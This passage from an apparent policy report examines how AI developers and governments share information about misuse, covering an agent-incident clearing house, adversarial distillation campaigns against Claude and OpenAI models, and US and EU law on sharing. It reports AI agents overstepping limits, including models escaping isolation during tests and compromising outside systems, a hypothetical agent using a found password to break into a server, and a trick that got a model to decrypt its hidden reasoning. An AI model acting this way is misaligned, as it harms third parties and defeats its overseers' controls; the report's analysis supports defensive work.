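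Secrecy would also create problems. The center's staff would need security clearances, which take a long time to obtain and are open only to US citizens. Hersman would therefore rely on a small group of cleared experts and on "tear line" reports, which omit the most secret parts so that more people can read them. A warning might still reach only a handful of people at each company. They might have to ask colleagues to tighten a filter without saying why, and a user who lost access would be even less likely to get an explanation.

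It is also unclear what the police could do with a report. Hersman wants the center kept separate from domestic law enforcement, with firewalls that stop shared threat data from leading to "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". But she also wants companies to report dangerous behaviour so the government can respond quickly. If the firewall protects users as well as companies, officials who learned of a planned attack through the center would need another way to involve the police. If it protects only companies, a user's conversations could lead to a prosecution. Hersman names the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for oversight, but doesn't settle this question.

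### When the agent is the problem

SAFE mainly addresses a different danger, that AI agents can cause harm nobody asked for. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or logging in to websites, with little supervision. Muncaster notes that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real targets during recent testing.

A company might ask an agent to fix a slow database, and the agent might find a password in an old file and use it to enter a supplier's server without permission. A useful report would give the model's version, the task, the tools the agent could use and the control that failed. It wouldn't need to name the employee who typed the request, because she did nothing wrong. Other companies could recreate the situation to see whether their own agents do the same.

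Ordinary vulnerability reports don't suit such cases well. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that there may be no patch to issue and no fixed signature to look for. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE's draft principles cover near misses. Its backers want to turn the lessons into tests and detection rules that anyone can reuse, and want SAFE to notify affected organisations promptly. In August 2026, they were still inviting the wider community to help develop the guidelines.

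OpenAI took a similar position in its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, which dealt largely with criminals and hostile states that use AI. According to Cyber Security News, the plan supported a real-time hub for coordinating cyber defence and faster sharing between AI developers through bodies like the Frontier Model Forum. In October the company published a blueprint for cyber defence, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which also draws on one of OpenAI's own failures. During internal tests with reduced safeguards, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

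OpenAI's blueprint asks governments to require developers, services that host models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. The proposed clearing house SAFE instead depends on organisations volunteering what they have learned. A legal requirement would reach companies that prefer not to join a clearing house, but the Forum's warning applies here too: a company that expects a penalty may be less open about its near misses.

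Reports about agents can be easier to share than reports about people because they need not identify a user. But they can be more embarrassing for the company that sends them, since an incident such as an agent's break-in may be the fault of its own product and make it look careless. Confidentiality and independent governance are therefore especially important for SAFE, while a channel for reporting misuse needs appeals and corrections more.

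The two kinds of case can also overlap. The group that stole API keys did so by planting instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. Other companies could use a description of how the system failed, which belongs in an exchange like SAFE, and the attackers' network addresses, which belong in a threat-intelligence feed.

The organisation under attack often can't tell whether a criminal directed the agent or the agent went beyond its task. Its logs show a login with a stolen password and a series of commands, which could look the same in both cases. The developer is better placed to find out because it may have the conversation in which the user gave the instructions. If the victim's report went straight to a shared list of misusers, other developers might ban a customer who had only asked the agent to make a database faster.

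## How developers share indicators of model copying

AI developers say little about the warnings they exchange on most kinds of misuse, but they have been more open about those on model copying. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving other developers technical indicators of copying. In April, OpenAI confirmed that it was exchanging information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum.

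### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, a company collects the outputs of someone else's model on a large scale and without permission. It can ask questions through an ordinary account and keep the answers, so it doesn't have to steal the model.

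A student model can learn directly from a teacher model's solutions. The teacher can also remove errors from the student's training data or grade its attempts at a problem, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Copiers especially want the chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. Many US developers hide these steps, so copiers try to trick the model into revealing them.

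The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* notes that every method it lists also has harmless uses. A physics teacher may ask a model for each step of a solution, and researchers often have one model grade another.

### Three campaigns against Claude

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

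| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought | Published basis for naming it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
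| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

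It is harder to tell how much the companies gained. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It argues that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens in one of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model. But the three companies got unequal shares. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it obtained only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than that dataset. CNAS accepts that measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, which outsiders can't do.

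### Why one prompt proves little

Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt the copiers used. It told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest businesses might write a similar prompt.

Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to copiers. In one week, every copier's account sends this prompt, and so does one in a thousand of the other accounts. Only 19% of the roughly 124,000 accounts that send it belong to copiers.

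Suppose the developer finds 300 accounts that pay with the same few cards. If the accounts were unrelated and honest, the developer would expect fewer than one of them to send the prompt. If 200 send it, somebody is almost certainly running them together.

That still doesn't prove copying. A company with 300 employees might pay for everyone's account with one card and give them all the same data-analysis tool. So Anthropic also looked at whether the prompts were highly repetitive, arrived in huge numbers and concentrated on a few abilities valuable for training. In its example, variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) also cautions that large business customers can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone is not enough to identify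 copying.

### Four prompts per user

The number of prompts from any one account can also be too low to notice. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, describes a campaign that OpenAI first spotted on July 1. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By July 28, when it stopped the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. By comparison, the accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each. A per-user limit on prompts would hardly have affected the July campaign.

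To get the model's hidden reasoning, the users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out in plain text. The model did so. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the users did not break the encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI has since fixed the bug.

Few ordinary users have reason to make such a request, so a single prompt was much stronger evidence here than in the data-analyst example. But outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August and presumably had to try it first, so a detector for this trick would flag them too.

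### From accounts to companies

Showing that accounts belong together is easier than establishing who controls them. Anthropic named the three companies with "high confidence" based on several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

Network addresses can link accounts, but they are weak evidence of who runs the accounts if everyone connects through a proxy. Shared payment methods have the same limitation, because a reseller may pay for many customers' accounts. The timing of MiniMax's switch to the new model doesn't prove much by itself, since honest customers also try new models on the first day. It is stronger evidence when combined with MiniMax's product plans, which matched the timing of the campaign.

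Request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, seems to be the best evidence of who is behind the copying. Anthropic used it to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's accounts with senior employees. Anthropic does not say which details matched. An impostor could perhaps fake them, but framing Moonshot would have required running millions of exchanges through Claude.

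In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic doesn't say whether they noticed independently, which would be strong corroboration, or went looking because Anthropic had told them whom to expect, which would be weaker.

In the same month, OpenAI alleged in a memo to a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes the memo. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini but did not explicitly name anyone.

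OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity in the July campaign to people working on behalf of Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was related.

### The proxy's other customers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services that resell access to US models. These services open large numbers of fraudulent accounts, both with the developer and on cloud platforms that offer its models, and spread their customers' requests across them. When the developer bans an account, the service replaces it. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours, so a list of banned email addresses would be out of date almost at once.

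One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some of those customers may just have wanted a lower price or lived in a country where Claude is unavailable.

Suppose 40% of the requests on such a network come from a copier. If the network gives each customer separate accounts in proportion to their traffic, 8,000 of the 20,000 accounts carry the copier's requests, and a developer that marked all 20,000 as "distillation" would mislabel the other 12,000. If the network spreads everyone's requests evenly across the accounts, every account carries some copying, but most of its requests come from other customers.

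In both cases, the developer could correctly label all 20,000 accounts "unauthorised reseller" and close them. It would be wrong only if it treated everyone who used them as a copier. A shared indicator should therefore describe what the sender knows about the proxy and leave out guesses about its customers.

Some intermediaries are legitimate, such as OpenRouter, which lets software companies reach many developers' models through one connection. CNAS points out that such services can present their own credentials to the developer, which would make their customers harder to tell apart. A developer that blocked such a service because of one copier would also cut off all the service's other customers.

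Since the summer, OpenAI has closed between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's campaign against distillation. The report describes OpenAI as removing whole networks at a time, so an account wrongly linked to a network could be closed with the rest.

Such mistakes seem to happen, but they are hard to confirm. On November 8, many users complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts, and some had received no email about it. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, found that people who had resold or shared access seemed to be hit hardest. Others said that only they had used their accounts, one of them just to read research papers on the free version. OpenAI had not explained the bans at the time, so the connection with distillation was speculation.

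### What the companies have shared

In its February report, Anthropic said it was sharing "technical indicators" with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. It did not list them.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to another version of the story, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*.

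In September, OpenAI said it had shared information about the July campaign with groups such as the Forum. It added that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. A description of the vulnerability was probably the most useful thing it could share, because other developers could test for it themselves, as they can with a jailbreak.

Public statements show only that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information. The companies have not said that they keep a common list of accounts or ban users together, though they may do so privately. Some commentators assumed much more than the statements show. Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft* (2026) said the three companies had "announced" the arrangement and called it a coordinated defence operation, but only OpenAI had confirmed its part, and only after reporters asked.

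It is also unclear whether one developer's warning has led another to find a campaign it would otherwise have missed. The corroboration that Anthropic mentions is the closest published example.

### The September advisory

In a public advisory on September 8, 2026, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of model copying: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet, the agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

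The agencies also described the "transfer stations" that resell access and how copiers automatically switched to another route when a developer blocked one. They advised developers to build comprehensive detection, to change a model's responses when they suspect malicious copying, and to share intelligence with each other and with infrastructure partners.

The advisory supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts, but it may not be fully independent of them. Developers and cloud companies hold most of the records of who queries their models, so the agencies probably relied partly on what those companies told them.

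### Why rivals have more reason to cooperate

An AI developer that helps a rival stop copying also protects its own sales, whereas a security company that shares an indicator usually helps a rival at some disadvantage to itself. If MiniMax had copied Gemini instead of Claude, it could still have used the result to compete with Claude. Other companies can then distil from the copy, as CNAS points out, so one successful campaign can create several cheap competitors.

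The evidence is also closer to what security companies already exchange. It includes proxy server addresses, payment cards used for hundreds of accounts and bursts of nearly identical prompts. A recipient can search its own records for all of these, and a match gives it its own evidence, which it could rarely get for a claim about what a user intended.

Each developer also sees only part of a campaign that uses several companies' services. CNAS gives the example of someone who reaches the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. But cloud companies have less reason to help, because they earn money from many developers' models, including those of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Amazon also promises customers that it won't share their prompts and outputs with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic may be unable to recognise a campaign that reaches Claude through Amazon.

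Cooperation may also be easier because the accused companies are outside the Forum. But American developers copy each other too. In his court case against OpenAI, Elon Musk said AI companies generally distil one another. When OpenAI's lawyer asked if that meant his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly", as Interconnects' *The distillation panic* recounts. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation covers only copying that benefits a foreign adversary, so a channel that used it would be of little help when one American company copied another.

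### Safety and market share

Developers also want to protect their income. According to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI labs billions of dollars in profit a year. Bloomberg also reports that the labs fear losing customers to cheap imitations.

Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models at a non-profit institute, thinks the term "distillation attack" is misleading. Distillation is a standard technique, and his own institute's models were trained partly on the outputs of closed ones. Developers' terms of service generally forbid using model outputs to build competing models, but developers have rarely enforced this rule. He thinks the wrongdoing is the use of false identities and of tricks for extracting hidden reasoning, which he would call jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that a campaign against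 distillation in general could lead to rules that make open models too risky for academics and small companies to use.

His distinction would also improve shared indicators. A sender can observe an "account opened with a false identity" or an "attempt to extract hidden reasoning," but usually has to infer "distillation," because that term describes what someone later does with the answers.

The developers reply that copying is a safety problem because the copier gets the abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic warns that copied models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, especially if the copier releases them openly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, makes a similar argument with an experiment. According to 新智元, OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and others on the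 summaries and final answers that users can see. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

This is good evidence that hidden reasoning can pass on dangerous skills. But the danger also depends on how the copier releases the new model, and a company that copied nothing could release an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The developers' safety concern can be genuine even though it coincides with their commercial interest. A better test of their motives would be whether they share warnings about weapons and fraud as readily, when they have less money at stake.

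US developers also face a charge of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on material from the internet, often without clear permission. Just Security raises this objection even though it argues for sanctions against the Chinese companies.

### Unpublished evidence and China's reply

Anthropic said it published its report to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. But it mostly published conclusions and the types of evidence behind them, not the metadata or network addresses that others would need to check its claims. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding more details for security reasons. The secrecy is understandable, since copiers who learned how they were detected could avoid detection next time. The developers could still let an independent expert examine the records and publish conclusions.

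Attribution can also take time. When a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. About two months later, OpenAI publicly linked people working for Moonshot to the July campaign.

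A developer can block a proxy network without knowing which company hired it, so a mistaken attribution does less harm in a private warning than in a public accusation. Accurate attribution matters much more when governments consider sanctions.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot had not commented on the July accusation when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it. In early 2025, after OpenAI first raised the issue, DeepSeek had not admitted to using distillation for its full models, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is DeepSeek’s AI ‘distillation’ theft?*. Outsiders therefore have only one detailed version of events, though the companies' silence is not evidence of guilt.

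China's government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the July claims "entirely unfounded". The day after the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique. The US agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself, so the ministry's point about the technique doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Later that month, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

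## What United States and European law allows companies to share

An AI developer that warns a rival about a user could face a privacy claim from that user, or an antitrust claim from customers who think the two companies have agreed on whom to serve. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk for warnings about attacks on computers. It offers little protection to a developer that warns others about a scammer or someone planning a poisoning.

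### What the 2015 Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, even where another law would forbid it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains that the Act also protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust liability for sharing, and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws. CNAS (2026) adds that regulators can't use the information against the company that shared it.

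The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information if they meet three conditions, according to the homeland security and justice departments' *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). A company must share an indicator or a defensive measure, such as a firewall rule; it must do so to protect a computer system or the data on it; and it must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Sharing that fails these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the company loses the Act's protection and has to comply with whatever other laws apply.

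An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify such things as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, or malicious command and control. A catch-all category covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, but only if no other law prohibits disclosing it.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a threat. The U.S. Code (2020), the official compilation of federal laws, defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm that system or the data on it, for example by exposing the data, altering it or blocking access to it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

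The rule on personal information can allow companies to share identifying details that others need to recognise an attack. A company that reports a phishing email can usually include the sender's address but should usually remove the recipients' names. DHS and DOJ also allow a company to name a hacked employee's account if recipients could not otherwise tell its messages apart from the employer's ordinary mail.

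Reviews of how the government handles personal information have been favourable. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that federal agencies met the Act's requirements for removing personal information. The finding provides little evidence about what companies send each other directly.

A company's protection from lawsuits depends partly on who receives the indicator. The company is protected if it sends the indicator to another company or through the Department of Homeland Security's official channel. If it emails the FBI instead, it generally keeps the antitrust and disclosure protections but not the protection from lawsuits. The Act also does not clearly protect a recipient that closes the wrong person's account.

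The U.S. Code also requires recipients to obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on an indicator. This probably gives a Traffic Light Protocol label more force than it has under FIRST's own rules, which contain no penalties.

### When someone only breaks the terms of service

The exclusion for terms of service applies only to actions that "solely" violate those terms, so it rules out less AI misuse than it seems to, even though AI developers ban people for many reasons that have nothing to do with hacking. DHS and DOJ point out that many terms of service also prohibit real attacks, and an attack is still a threat when it also breaks a contract.

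A developer can share indicators of API key theft because a thief who uses a stolen key gains unauthorised access to a computer system, as well as breaking the terms of service. Someone who shares a chatbot password with a friend, by contrast, has probably only broken the terms.

The exclusion also applies only to consumer agreements, so it does not cover a company that breaks a commercial contract for access to a model. The company's conduct must still meet the main definition of a threat, however. That definition is the bigger obstacle for AI developers because it concerns harm to computers and data, and much AI misuse harms people without attacking either.

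### A domain, a phishing account and a biology question

A malware server's domain is the easy case. The server sends instructions to infected machines, which is malicious command and control, and DHS and DOJ give the domain names of botnet servers as an example of what companies may share. The domain usually contains no personal information to remove. An AI developer that found it in a user's code could send it to a rival with the Act's full protection.

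Suppose a user asks a model for phishing emails that send office workers to a fake login page. Stealing passwords this way is a cybersecurity threat, so the developer can share the text of the emails and the address of the page. If the user registered with the email address that sent the messages, the developer can probably share that email address too.

If he registered with a different address, the case for sharing it is weaker because it doesn't appear in the attack. The developer might have to rely on the catch-all category, where other privacy laws apply again. The developer should also remove the names of any targets he pasted into the chat. If the emails only persuade people to send money to a fake investment firm, they may not threaten a computer system.

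**Suspicious biology questions.** A user asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium, dry it and grind it into a fine powder. This is the most dangerous of the three cases, but the questions are very unlikely to be a cyber threat indicator because nobody has attacked a computer, whether or not the model answers. The questions may also be protected speech, and they may violate nothing except the developer's usage policy.

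The answer might change if the user got past the model's safeguards with a jailbreak. The developer could argue that the jailbreak is a method of defeating a security control and share it on that basis. But the Act defines security controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data, while a filter on biology answers protects people, so it is unsettled whether such a filter counts as a security control. Even if it does, the developer could usually describe the jailbreak without naming the user, so it would have trouble showing that it needed to share his name.

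The next table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of AI misuse. The answers are judgements, not rulings.

| What a developer wants to share | Is it a cyber threat indicator? |
| --- | --- |
| Network addresses of people using stolen API keys | Yes, because they have gained unauthorised access |
| A prompt that makes a model reveal its hidden reasoning | Probably, because it defeats a control that keeps data confidential |
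| Addresses of proxies that resell access to a model | Arguable, since some resellers only break the terms of service |
| Accounts that translated scripts for a romance scam | Probably not, unless the scammers also attack computers or accounts |
| Accounts that wrote covert propaganda | Probably not, and the First Amendment may protect some of it |

Model copying fits the existing definitions better than scams or biology do, because the copier wants information the developer tries to keep secret. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance thinks one could make a good argument that these definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he told Roll Call he would "absolutely" update them to include distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

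The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that several experts called insufficient data sharing a key challenge for defenders who use AI, and it lists better threat sharing as an option for policymakers. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), those experts also said companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools because liability is uncertain.

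### Two lapses and a deadline in December

Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term, which ended in September 2025. Since then, it has extended the law through temporary funding bills, with two lapses. Bureaucracy Times takes the dates of those lapses from CISA's guidance.

| Period | Status of the Act |
| --- | --- |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
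| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to September 2026 | In force under another extension |
| Until December 11, 2026 | In force after a further extension |

A stopgap funding bill extended the Act to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). At the end of November, Congress had not passed the next funding bill. Lawmakers expected another temporary one, lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Earlier temporary bills also extended the Act, so another short extension seems likely, but it was not certain in early December, when the Act was days from lapsing for a third time.

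Few politicians openly oppose the law. The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only if it includes an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to past work on online disinformation by the agency CISA. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which people often call "CISA 2015".

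Peters has introduced two bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. One makes no other changes, and the other would also have protected companies retroactively for sharing during the 2025 lapse. The Trump administration's cyber officials also want a simple extension. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the extension.

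### What happened to sharing during the lapse

In November 2025, the Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act, companies might share less information and the market for cybersecurity services might collapse. A year later, the business groups argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides.

Daniel saw much less damage, telling Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. The uncertainty may still have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. He favours renewal, so he had no obvious reason to play down the harm.

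But he gave no figures, and his alliance's members would probably be the last to stop sharing, because they have established legal arrangements and must contribute data every week. Companies could also wait out a six-week lapse, especially if they expected Congress to restore the law. The effect on newcomers matters more for AI developers, who are still deciding what to exchange and would have to persuade their lawyers first.

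### What antitrust law allows

In April 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Threat data is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious file or the source of an attack. It differs from prices, production figures and business plans, which rivals could use to coordinate how they compete.

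The agencies said they would look at the purpose of an exchange, the kind of information and the likely effect on competition. This helps developers that want to share a jailbreak or a proxy's address. But their policy statement does not bind courts or stop customers from suing. The statement also referred companies to the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.

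The 2015 Act went further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, but under section 1507(e) nothing in the Act permits price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. A phisher's email address can be both a cyber threat indicator and a customer's details. One such address, shared with evidence of an attack, looks like an indicator, while a file naming 20,000 banned customers without evidence looks much more like a customer list. How a court would distinguish the two is unsettled.

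### Sharing a warning or agreeing on a ban

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed companies to exchange information about untrustworthy customers. Cement makers promised builders enough cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some builders ordered the full amount from several makers so they could profit if the price rose. The makers began sharing details of these contracts and circulating lists of customers who paid late. The Court found no agreement on how members should treat the customers on these lists, and ruled that the exchange was lawful.

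AI developers could follow the same approach. If company A tells company B that an account was used to write malware, and B checks its own records before closing a matching account, each company has made its own decision. But if they agree beforehand that both will ban any user either one bans, a court could treat that agreement on whom to refuse as a group boycott.

Good intentions might not be enough to defend such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. A joint ban on suspected terrorists is much easier to defend than a ban on price competition, and courts don't automatically condemn every joint refusal to deal. But the developers could avoid most of the argument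 by deciding separately whom to ban, as Lantern's members must.

The antitrust risk is probably greater for model copying because the companies developers want to block are also their competitors. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all blocked Moonshot after exchanging evidence, Moonshot could claim that they had acted together to weaken a rival. Each developer would have a good answer to that claim if it had independent evidence of fraudulent accounts.

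European competition law raises a similar question. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shared register of borrowers' debts does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot see which competitor supplied the information, and all lenders can use the register on equal terms. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a shared list of their users might fail the first condition. Hiding the sender would also conflict with the need to trace where information came from, unless a clearing house kept the sender's name and answered questions about the evidence.

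### Requests for clearer rules

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that developers exchanging information about model copying were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share. The Frontier Model Forum says its own arrangements ensure that members comply.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Developers already exchange technical information through the Forum, which supports Altman's view for that kind of sharing. Those exchanges don't show that developers could, without legal risk, agree on joint bans or on slowing their research.

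On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit is not about misuse indicators, and its claims are unproven. But company lawyers will probably notice that public statements about safety were enough to prompt an antitrust suit.

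In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies need special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could explain, for example, that developers may exchange a jailbreak but should decide on bans separately. An exemption passed by Congress could block suits by customers, but guidance would not, so developers would still face some of the risk that worries them.

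### Whether a developer may disclose a chat

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain online services may disclose their customers' communications. Congress wrote it for email and remote data processing, and how it applies to chatbots is unsettled.

Unlike an email provider, which carries messages between other people, a chatbot developer receives users' messages in its own system. It could therefore argue that it is the recipient of a prompt and may consent to disclosing it. The user could reply that the developer provides remote computing, which the statute also covers, and processes the prompt on the user's behalf. But the remote-computing rule applies only if the provider handles the data solely to store or process it for the customer. A developer that also trains its models on chats might fall outside the rule and so face fewer limits on disclosure.

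If the statute covers a chatbot, it treats the contents of a conversation differently from account records, such as a name, email address or network address.

| | To another AI developer | To the US government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account records | Allowed | Only under an exception, such as consent, an emergency or a legal demand |
| Contents of chats | Only under an exception, such as consent or protecting the provider's own rights or property | Also allowed in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury |

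A developer could send a suspect's email address to a competitor more freely than to the police. In an emergency, the developer could share chats more freely with the government, because the exception for threats to life doesn't cover disclosure to another company. If a user seemed about to release a pathogen, the developer could give the chat to the FBI but would need another exception to give it to Google.

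Sharing a description of a chat instead of the chat itself may still disclose its "contents", which the statute defines to include any information about the substance or meaning of a communication. For example, the note "this user asked how to make anthrax" reveals the substance of a conversation even though it quotes nothing, while the note "this account used a stolen card" does not.

User consent is the most obvious way around these limits. Developers could say in their privacy policies that they share evidence of serious misuse with other companies, although users might dispute whether accepting a long document amounts to consent. A company that shares more than its policy allows could face an FTC case for deceiving customers.

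The 2015 Act overrides these limits for material that clearly qualifies as a cyber threat indicator, so a developer could share the part of a chat that contains working malware. The Act does not cover the biology questions, which remain subject to the older law.

### What EU law asks of a shared list

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American developers that offer their models to people in the EU. Email addresses and account numbers are personal data under the GDPR. A match found through private set intersection would also be personal data, even though the method reveals less about people whose records don't match.

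Suppose a pharmacology student in Lyon asks a chatbot about nerve agents for an exam. Company A bans her by mistake and adds her email address to a list that four other developers use.

Company A needs a legal basis to share her address, and each recipient needs one to use it. They would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which requires a genuine purpose, data necessary for that purpose, and a judgement that her interests do not outweigh the companies'. The GDPR's introduction recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Preventing chemical attacks is surely one too, but the companies would have to explain why they needed her address when they could have shared a description of the suspicious prompts.

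The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences. Private companies may process it only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law allows them to. The law is unsettled on how far this restriction covers a company's own suspicion that someone has committed a crime, and the answer may differ between countries. In the Netherlands, banks and insurers share a register of people involved in fraud under a protocol that the Dutch data protection authority has licensed. AI developers might need similar permission there.

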